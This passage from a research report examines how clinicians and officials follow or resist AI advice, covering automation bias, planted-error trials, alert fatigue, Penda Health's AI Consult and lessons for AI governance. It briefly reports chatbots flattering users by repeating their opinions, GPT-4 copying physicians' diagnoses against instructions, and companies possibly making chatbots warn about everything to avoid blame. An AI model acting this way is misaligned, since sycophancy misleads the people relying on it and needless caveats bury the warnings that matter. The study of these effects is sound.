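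Warning people about sycophancy is less reliable. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes how additional training on computer-generated examples made models repeat users' opinions less often and stopped them from following incorrect ones. The training worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims that the model could not identify as true or false. But the study tested 2023 models on simple questions, and training a model to reject an incorrect sum may not teach it to give a minister a balanced list of arguments.

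Officials can use Conlon and Schwardmann's method to get a more balanced list of arguments. They can describe a proposal to the chatbot in two separate conversations, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and combine the arguments from both. If an argument appears in only one list, the chatbot might have left it out had the official asked only once.

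## How far trained experts follow wrong advice

Users also have to notice some chatbot errors that have nothing to do with what they hope to hear. Shaw and Nave's volunteers mostly missed them, but officials and safety reviewers usually know their subject, so trained professionals are a better guide to how they would behave. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can take a case with a known diagnosis, plant an error in the advice, and score what the doctor does next.

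### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong suggestion despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation has led people to make both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring work, and that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

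A safety reviewer would make a commission error by accepting a chatbot's false statement that a model had failed a weapons-related test, and an omission error by never asking about a test that the chatbot's summary left out. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that doctors read images much less accurately both when the AI made a wrong suggestion and when it missed a cancer. The chatbot trials have mostly tested deliberately wrong suggestions, so they provide little evidence about omission errors.

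### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. Half could see the unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult the advice.

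The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

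Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The physicians might have done just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's notes. The trial would then show that wrong advice is harmful, but not that physicians defer to machines in particular.

The trial also had no group without advice, a gap it shares with Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery. Part of the 28 points may be the benefit that correct advice would have brought, rather than harm from the errors. Two more groups would separate these effects: one with no advice, and one with the same wrong advice attributed to a human colleague. With invented scores, the results on the three altered cases might look like this:

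| What the physicians receive | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Correct advice from the chatbot | 85 |
| No advice | 77 |
| Wrong advice, attributed to a colleague | 60 |
| The same wrong advice, attributed to the chatbot | 57 |

Here, of the 28 points, 8 are a lost benefit, 17 are harm that the wrong advice would do whatever its source, and only 3 come from trusting a machine more than a person.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups of physicians did nearly 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. Radiologists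 rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to either group's diagnostic accuracy.

Individual physicians varied widely. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28 per cent gave the right one both times. The other physicians did worse, with 42 per cent misled both times and 17 per cent never misled.

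The label may matter more when people have not seen the advisor make a mistake. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. This fits the earlier findings that people often trust an algorithm at first and lose confidence after seeing it fail.

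The objection seems right about the cause, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. A ministry choosing between a chatbot and a human consultant should ask how often each is wrong on the kind of question it faces, and how easily its staff could spot the errors. It has little reason to assume that staff would examine a consultant's wrong advice more critically than a chatbot's.

### How much expertise protects

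Knowing the subject helps people resist bad advice, though how much it helps varies between studies. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

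People don't always reject advice they distrust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, whereas the participants in the pilot study judged short written primary care cases.

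The most encouraging result about experts comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians pictures of skin conditions, each with an AI system's diagnosis. Some participants also read an explanation written by a language model. With an explanation, the public's accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while the explanation itself may help convince less experienced users.

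However, wrong advice could turn few of the physicians' answers from right to wrong, because working alone they named the correct condition first in only 11.5 per cent of cases. Their task was harder than that of the public, who chose between two options and started at 69.7 per cent accuracy. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to medical students and found that a larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This comparison partly measures skill, because someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the cases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

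A better method counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used it to study 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI assistant that searches and cites medical texts, and could revise their own. When only the assistant was right, the physicians switched to its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When only the physician was right, they gave up their own answer 35.4 per cent of the time. These rates are close to the 60 and 30 per cent in the earlier arithmetic, and much better than indiscriminate trust would produce.

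The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The paper's counts imply that the assistant was right about 87.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

Counting how often experts agree with a wrong AI can overstate its influence, because some of them would have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI failed to correct these mistakes but did not cause them. Only the other 12 readings changed from right to wrong because the pathologist adopted the AI's error.

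### How much correct advice helps

In trials with planted errors, the advice is wrong far more often than a good system's would be. When researchers don't alter the advice, it usually corrects more errors than it causes. In the lung pathology trial, 9.1 per cent of assisted readings changed from wrong to right, and 0.6 per cent lost accuracy. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, assistance led to 110 corrections and 23 new errors.

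The evidence that AI helps experts is strongest for spotting things in images. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The AI systems used for this do a narrow task and are not chatbots.

In an early trial of diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians gained more from GPT-4 on treatment decisions, where they weigh risks and there is often no single right answer, as in much policy work. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through five cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent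 and those without it 35.7, a gain of 6.5 points after adjustment, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scoring gave credit for good answers but did not deduct points for bad ones. Rates of potentially harmful answers, which were checked separately, were similar in both groups.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues later reused the cases from the failed diagnosis trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and criticise both. Physicians scored 75 per cent without AI and between 82 and 85 per cent with it. The researchers credit the new instructions, but their participants also had more experience with chatbots. Only 8 per cent had never used one, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

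The accuracy an advisor needs to do more good than harm depends on how much right advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts. Members of the public in Xu's study who saw the language model's explanations gained 13.4 points from right advice and lost 21.1 from wrong advice, so they would break even if the AI were right about 61 per cent of the time (21.1 ÷ 34.5). It was right 83 per cent of the time, and they gained 7.7 points overall. For participants who saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, the break-even point was about 63 per cent. The explanations made both right and wrong advice more influential, which helped on average because the AI was usually right.

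### Skill after the AI is gone

If expertise protects people from wrong advice, regular use of AI could weaken that protection by giving experts less practice. The evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes with software that marks possible growths on the screen.

A 2025 Polish study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using AI routinely. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Sánchez considers this a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

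A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
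|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. The Norwegian results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27 per cent, while the Norwegian margins of error allow for a fall of at most 24 per cent among experienced doctors and 21 per cent among the others. The comparison is rough, since the studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

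Both studies concern the skill of noticing something on a screen. An official who stops drafting risk assessments might lose a different skill, such as knowing which questions to ask, at a different rate.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

Physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and still scored much lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

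Explaining an AI's reasoning doesn't reliably stop experts from following its wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Citations should work better because readers can check them. Before physicians made a final decision, Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each source supported the assistant's answer.

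| | A source seemed to support the assistant's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician switched to the assistant's right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician kept a right answer when the assistant was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it, but usually gave in when they thought they had found some. The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the sources, so harder questions might explain some of the pattern. Their explanation is that a text can be about the right disease without proving the answer. A memo on an AI bill could mislead in the same way if it cited a real study of the right subject that did not support the memo's claim, so checking that the study exists would not be enough.

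A simpler remedy is to warn people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI. Warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. The participants had no medical knowledge to rely on, so the effect may be larger or smaller for experts.

A warning that makes people suspicious of all advice also leads them to reject good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, only the assistant was right in 171 cases and only the physician in 48. If a warning had led the physicians to reject an extra 10 per cent of the advice in both groups of cases, they would have kept about five more right answers but missed about 17 corrections. Such a warning improves overall accuracy only when the advisor is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

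This harm grows as AI improves, as the earlier arithmetic showed. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA*, a medical journal, warns that doctors could make care worse by overseeing an AI system that is consistently better than they are.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports this suggestion from Xu and colleagues, who ran the dermatology study. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own, and more participants were deferential when the AI's diagnosis came first. Among physicians who read a language model's explanation, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points.

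The evidence for this is weak. The study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Among the public, the rise averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, probably because the AI was usually right, so deferring to it did little harm on average.

Everett and colleagues tested how the remedy affects physicians' performance when the advice is good. They randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see GPT-4's analysis at the start or to commit to an answer first. Overall scores were 85 per cent for those who saw the analysis at the start and 82 per cent for those who committed first, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who committed first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient,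 and took about a minute longer per case. The researchers planted no errors in the analysis, so the trial could not show how many mistakes committing first would have prevented.

Having physicians commit to an answer first also affected the AI. Physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, GPT-4's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When GPT-4 answered without seeing the diagnoses, its list included all three in 3 per cent of cases. The model sometimes followed the physician's answer despite instructions to disregard it.

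An official can avoid this by writing down an estimate, asking the chatbot in a new conversation that does not mention the estimate, and then comparing the two. The few extra minutes are easier to justify for a decision about releasing a model than for a routine summary. The official should also be willing to change the estimate, since the physicians who committed first seem to have lost points by keeping answers that GPT-4 could have improved.

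## What happens when an advisor warns too often

The medical trials mostly measured how doctors respond to wrong answers, but an advisor that checks every draft policy or release plan would mostly produce warnings, and people can get used to dismissing those. Hospitals have had this problem for two decades. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds an allergy, an unusual dose or a risky combination. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

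Ray and Wilson (2026) define alert fatigue as dismissing alerts because they are too numerous or irrelevant. They add that researchers lack clear criteria for identifying it.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46 to 96 per cent. Doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

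Many of these overrides were justified. Doctors often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or that they would monitor the patient. Expert reviewers judged 29 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For allergy alerts the range was 63 to 100 per cent, and for drug combinations it was 0 to 95 per cent. Harm was uncommon. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, adverse events followed 2.3, 2.5 and 6 per cent of overridden alerts, and some of those events would have happened anyway.

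Doctors with a high override rate are therefore not necessarily careless. It is more worrying that they may override serious alerts as readily as minor ones. In one of those three studies, doctors overrode 89 per cent of alerts about the most serious drug combinations and 85 per cent of alerts about the least serious.

### Repetition and workload

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. People may get more alerts than they can sort through (overload), or an alert may lose its effect as people get used to it (desensitisation). Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included drug alerts and more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

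Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, and acceptance fell by 10 per cent for every rise of five percentage points in that share. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode repeats of it 88 per cent of the time. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

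The researchers found no sign that new reminders lost their effect over time, but they could track only six of them. They cite a study in which the response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks, so people may still become desensitised in some settings.

Going by the 30 per cent figure, an extra warning may reduce the total number of warnings people act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them accepts an average of 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14 per cent and the average to 0.56. This calculation assumes that the extra reminder causes the drop, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove.

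### How much computer prompts help

Prompts still do some good on average. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. Prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Without prompts, the share was typically about 39 per cent, so most patients still went without that care even with prompts. In the 30 trials that reported whether patients reached a clinical goal, such as a target blood pressure, the median gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

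Results varied widely, and a quarter of trials reported gains of at least 10 points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. Systems that made doctors record a reason for declining a recommendation did 4.8 points better than other systems. Researchers had considered alert fatigue when designing only 17 of the trials, too few to show whether doing so helps.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

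When serious flaws are rare, even a good advisor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 decisions contain a serious flaw, and an advisor catches 90 per cent of the flawed ones. The table shows how the share of warnings that are false alarms depends on how often the advisor wrongly flags the 990 sound decisions.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions | Wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions |
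|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 99 | About 10 |
| Total alarms | 108 | About 19 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 48% |
| Alarms to check for each flaw found | 12 | About 2 |

With the higher false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 1 per cent to only about 8 per cent. If each check takes a day, a reviewer spends 12 days checking alarms for every flaw found. Dismissing the alarm is sensible if the flaw would take less than 12 days to fix later, as with a drafting mistake that an official can easily correct, but not if the flaw could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

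A reviewer who dismisses every alarm lets all ten flaws through instead of one. The reviewer also loses a good way to choose which decisions to check. Someone with time to check 108 decisions would find nine flaws by checking those that raised alarms, but only about one by choosing at random.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such an advisor. The one with the higher false-alarm rate is right on 900 of the 1,000 decisions. An advisor that never warned anyone would be right on 990, but it would miss all 10 decisions that needed a warning.

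### A language model that checks clinicians' work

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid alert fatigue when it built AI Consult, a safety check that runs on GPT-4o. Its users are clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. According to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, an earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The new version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it, and returns one of three colours:

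- **Green:** the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** the model has a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to read.
- **Red:** the model sees a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the message before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

Early versions of Penda's advisor gave red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that clinicians there did not normally record. Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because a diagnosis depends on them.

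Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the others, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, March and April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

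The tool seemed to help less before Penda coached its staff. In February, the reductions were 6.4 per cent for diagnosis and 4.3 per cent for treatment, and neither was statistically significant. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it.

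Coaching may not explain all of the difference between the two periods. Penda also sped up the software and refined its alerts during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. But clinicians with the tool began to make fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts, which suggests they learned from the warnings.

### The later trial

A randomised trial at Penda's clinics then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference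 could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and choose more appropriate diagnoses and treatments. Kwan and colleagues similarly found that prompts improved care more clearly than they improved patients' health.

The trial also showed that people often fail to act fully on good warnings. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. False alarms cannot explain most of these responses, so making warnings more accurate may not be enough to make people act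 on them. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice.

Ignoring most advice doesn't protect people from bad advice either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by much of the same team, examined 1,469 records from 2024, before Penda introduced the colours. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of visits. The model gave harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

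Rare successes can be hard to see in averages. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". One such case among thousands of patients would barely change a trial's failure rate.

### Warnings about AI policies and release plans

None of these studies tested an advisor on AI governance, so applying their findings to that field is an inference. Suppose a ministry runs every draft AI policy through a chatbot that lists 15 risks each time. Officials would probably start to skim the lists and could miss the one risk that should have stopped a draft.

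Generic caveats are warnings too. If a chatbot tells every company that its release plan "carries legal and security risks", good plans get the caveat as often as bad ones, so a reviewer in the earlier example who read it should still put the probability of a serious flaw at 1 per cent. The caveat may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide, and it distracts from more specific warnings. This may partly explain why a warning failed in the tariff case, if officials did use a chatbot. The chatbots called the formula crude and risky, but officials who see such language in most answers have little reason to take notice of it.

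Developers may have reasons to keep caveats that users ignore. American Medical News (2009) reported experts' view that fear of lawsuits may discourage makers of prescribing software from reducing alerts. An AI company could similarly prefer to have its chatbot warn about everything rather than risk blame for a missing warning.

The medical evidence suggests some ways to make warnings more useful:

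- **Be specific.** "The plan relies on a filter that nobody has tested in Chinese" gives a reviewer something to check. "Safeguards may fail" does not.
- **Avoid repetition.** A policy may go through ten drafts. The advisor could repeat a warning only if the relevant clause or the evidence has changed, and keep a list of unresolved warnings that officials can open at any time.
- **Warn early.** Penda found that clinicians were reluctant to change a plan they had already explained to the patient. A company that has announced a launch date may be just as reluctant.
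- **Ask for a reason.** Reviewers could dismiss minor warnings freely but have to write down why they rejected a serious one. A later reviewer could then check the reason.

A doctor writing prescriptions may see several alerts during a short visit, while a company may have weeks to review a major release. The company can therefore justify investigating many false alarms if the danger is serious enough and its reviewers actually have the time.

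### The danger of warning less

An advisor that warns less often may also miss more flaws. Suppose a developer reduces the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent, but the advisor now catches seven of the ten flaws instead of nine. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the alarms reviewers check. Suppose they check a fifth of the alarms before the change and four-fifths after it.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Original advisor | Quieter advisor |
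|---|---|---|
| Total alarms | 108 | About 17 |
| Flaws found if reviewers check every alarm | 9 | 7 |
| Flaws found if reviewers check a fifth of the original advisor's alarms and four-fifths of the quieter one's | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The quieter advisor is better for busy reviewers who skip most alarms. A safety team that investigates every alarm should keep the original advisor, because the quieter one would let two additional serious flaws through. A company might therefore want different settings for routine policy drafts and for the release of its most capable model.

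Feedback from users will tend to push developers towards fewer warnings, whether or not fewer would be better. Users notice false alarms and can complain about them, but they may never learn of a flaw the advisor missed. Sycophancy could add to the pressure, since people who like their plan rarely want to hear what is wrong with it.

Using past dismissals to decide which warnings to remove is also risky. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a program that learned from doctors' earlier overrides and predicted with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy which alerts they would override. But some of the alerts it would have filtered out might have been important, and doctors disagree about which are safe to remove. If officials have been ignoring good warnings, a filter that learns from their behaviour would hide those warnings from everyone.

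Graded warnings reduce this danger because a moderate concern stays available without interrupting anyone. They also create a new danger, because people may treat green as approval. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits where the tool's final response on the diagnosis was red, but also in 21 per cent of visits where it was green. For the choice of medical tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour. A reviewer who skipped every plan marked green would make the omission error that automation bias produces.

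Setting the threshold well requires evidence about missed flaws as well as false alarms. Penda could learn quickly because its tool ran more than 8,000 checks a day. If a company makes 20 release decisions a year and one in 100 has a serious flaw, it would encounter such a flaw only about once every five years. Rather than wait for real flaws, the company could insert known ones into copies of old release plans and count how many the advisor catches, although this would test only for the kinds of flaw its staff had already thought of.

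## Whether the evidence carries over to officials and AI companies

Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from clinics, forecasting tournaments and experiments with volunteers. Only a few studies and cases involve governments, and almost none involve decisions about AI. Penda's clinics ran thousands of checks a day, and researchers could see within two weeks whether a patient's treatment had failed, but a ministry drafting an AI law gets no such feedback.

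### How the settings differ

| | Clinics | Forecasting tournaments | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Days to months | Weeks to months | Often years, sometimes never |
| Is there a right answer? | Usually, for a diagnosis | Yes, once the event is decided | For questions of fact, but not for choices between aims |
| Similar cases | Thousands | Hundreds | A few a year |
| Who decides | Usually one clinician | One forecaster or a small team | Layers of staff, then ministers or executives |
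| What deciders stand to gain | Little from any particular diagnosis | Points or prizes for accuracy | Revenue, votes or reputation, which may depend on the answer |

Slow feedback makes misleading advice more likely to persist, because people cannot learn which advisor to trust. Suppose an official is right 70 per cent of the time and a chatbot 80 per cent, with independent errors. The official would need about 150 decisions with known outcomes before they could probably distinguish the chatbot's lead clearly from luck. A tournament can include that many questions in a season, but a company that makes 20 release decisions a year would need more than seven years, and the chatbot would be obsolete long before then.

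Misleading advice is also harder to catch when a question has no right answer. If two officials disagree about how much risk the public should accept, no later event will show that a chatbot misled either of them. The accuracy figures from medicine and forecasting apply only to the factual part of such a decision.

Having few cases makes errors easier to correct in one respect, because people can spend longer on each case. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 75 minutes for six cases, while a company can spend weeks on one release and check every source in a memo.

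Having several people make a decision can help or hurt. A second reader may catch an error that the first missed, unless both rely on the same chatbot or each assumes that the other has checked.

The last row of the table probably matters most. An executive may want the answer that allows a release, whereas a forecaster gains only by being right and a doctor rarely has a stake in which of two diagnoses is correct. Nearly all the experiments involved people with no reason to prefer a wrong answer, so the results may understate how often people who make AI governance decisions would misuse advice.

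### Civil servants and algorithmic advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) studied how people in the Netherlands use advice in a typical public-sector task. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence they had. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first experiment found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

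The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for "selective adherence", or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. When the prediction was unfavourable, 12.3 per cent of participants followed it for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority and 8.6 per cent for other teachers. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction and is easier to pass. Advice from a human expert produced much the same pattern.

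Those participants were ordinary citizens. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the timing may explain this. The study took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in pursuing parents over childcare benefits, so civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger. Alternatively, officials may generally be more careful than the public. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

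A similar bias could affect AI policy. An official who thinks start-ups are reckless might accept a chatbot's poor safety rating of a start-up but question the same rating of an established company. Given the result for civil servants, this should be tested rather than assumed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government should address both cognitive biases and the organisations in which people work. An experiment on individuals cannot show how a biased rating would affect decisions after passing through several layers of management.

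### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a national security experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

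The researchers also measured how familiar participants were with AI, how much they knew about it and how much experience they had with it. People with a little background in AI changed their answers most often after receiving its advice:

| Measure of AI background | Switched, lowest background | Switched, at the peak | Switched, highest background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
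| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds for officials, a short course on AI could make a sceptical official rely on it more, and only deeper knowledge would reduce that reliance. A minimal course might therefore satisfy a law that requires AI literacy but leave staff near the level of knowledge at which reliance is highest. However, the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it does not show what a course would do.

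The switching rates also combine switches towards right and wrong advice, so a low rate among knowledgeable people could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Few participants had much technical knowledge. Only 25 of 9,016 gave fully correct answers to both knowledge questions.

People switched most often for the human analyst when the researchers said the advisor had been extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they said the advisor was still being tested. An official may therefore trust an unproven chatbot more than an unproven colleague.

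Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public as participants by pointing out that fairly junior military staff, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. That is a reasonable defence for their subject, but it is also a reason for caution in applying their results to AI governance, where senior people decide slowly and with staff support.

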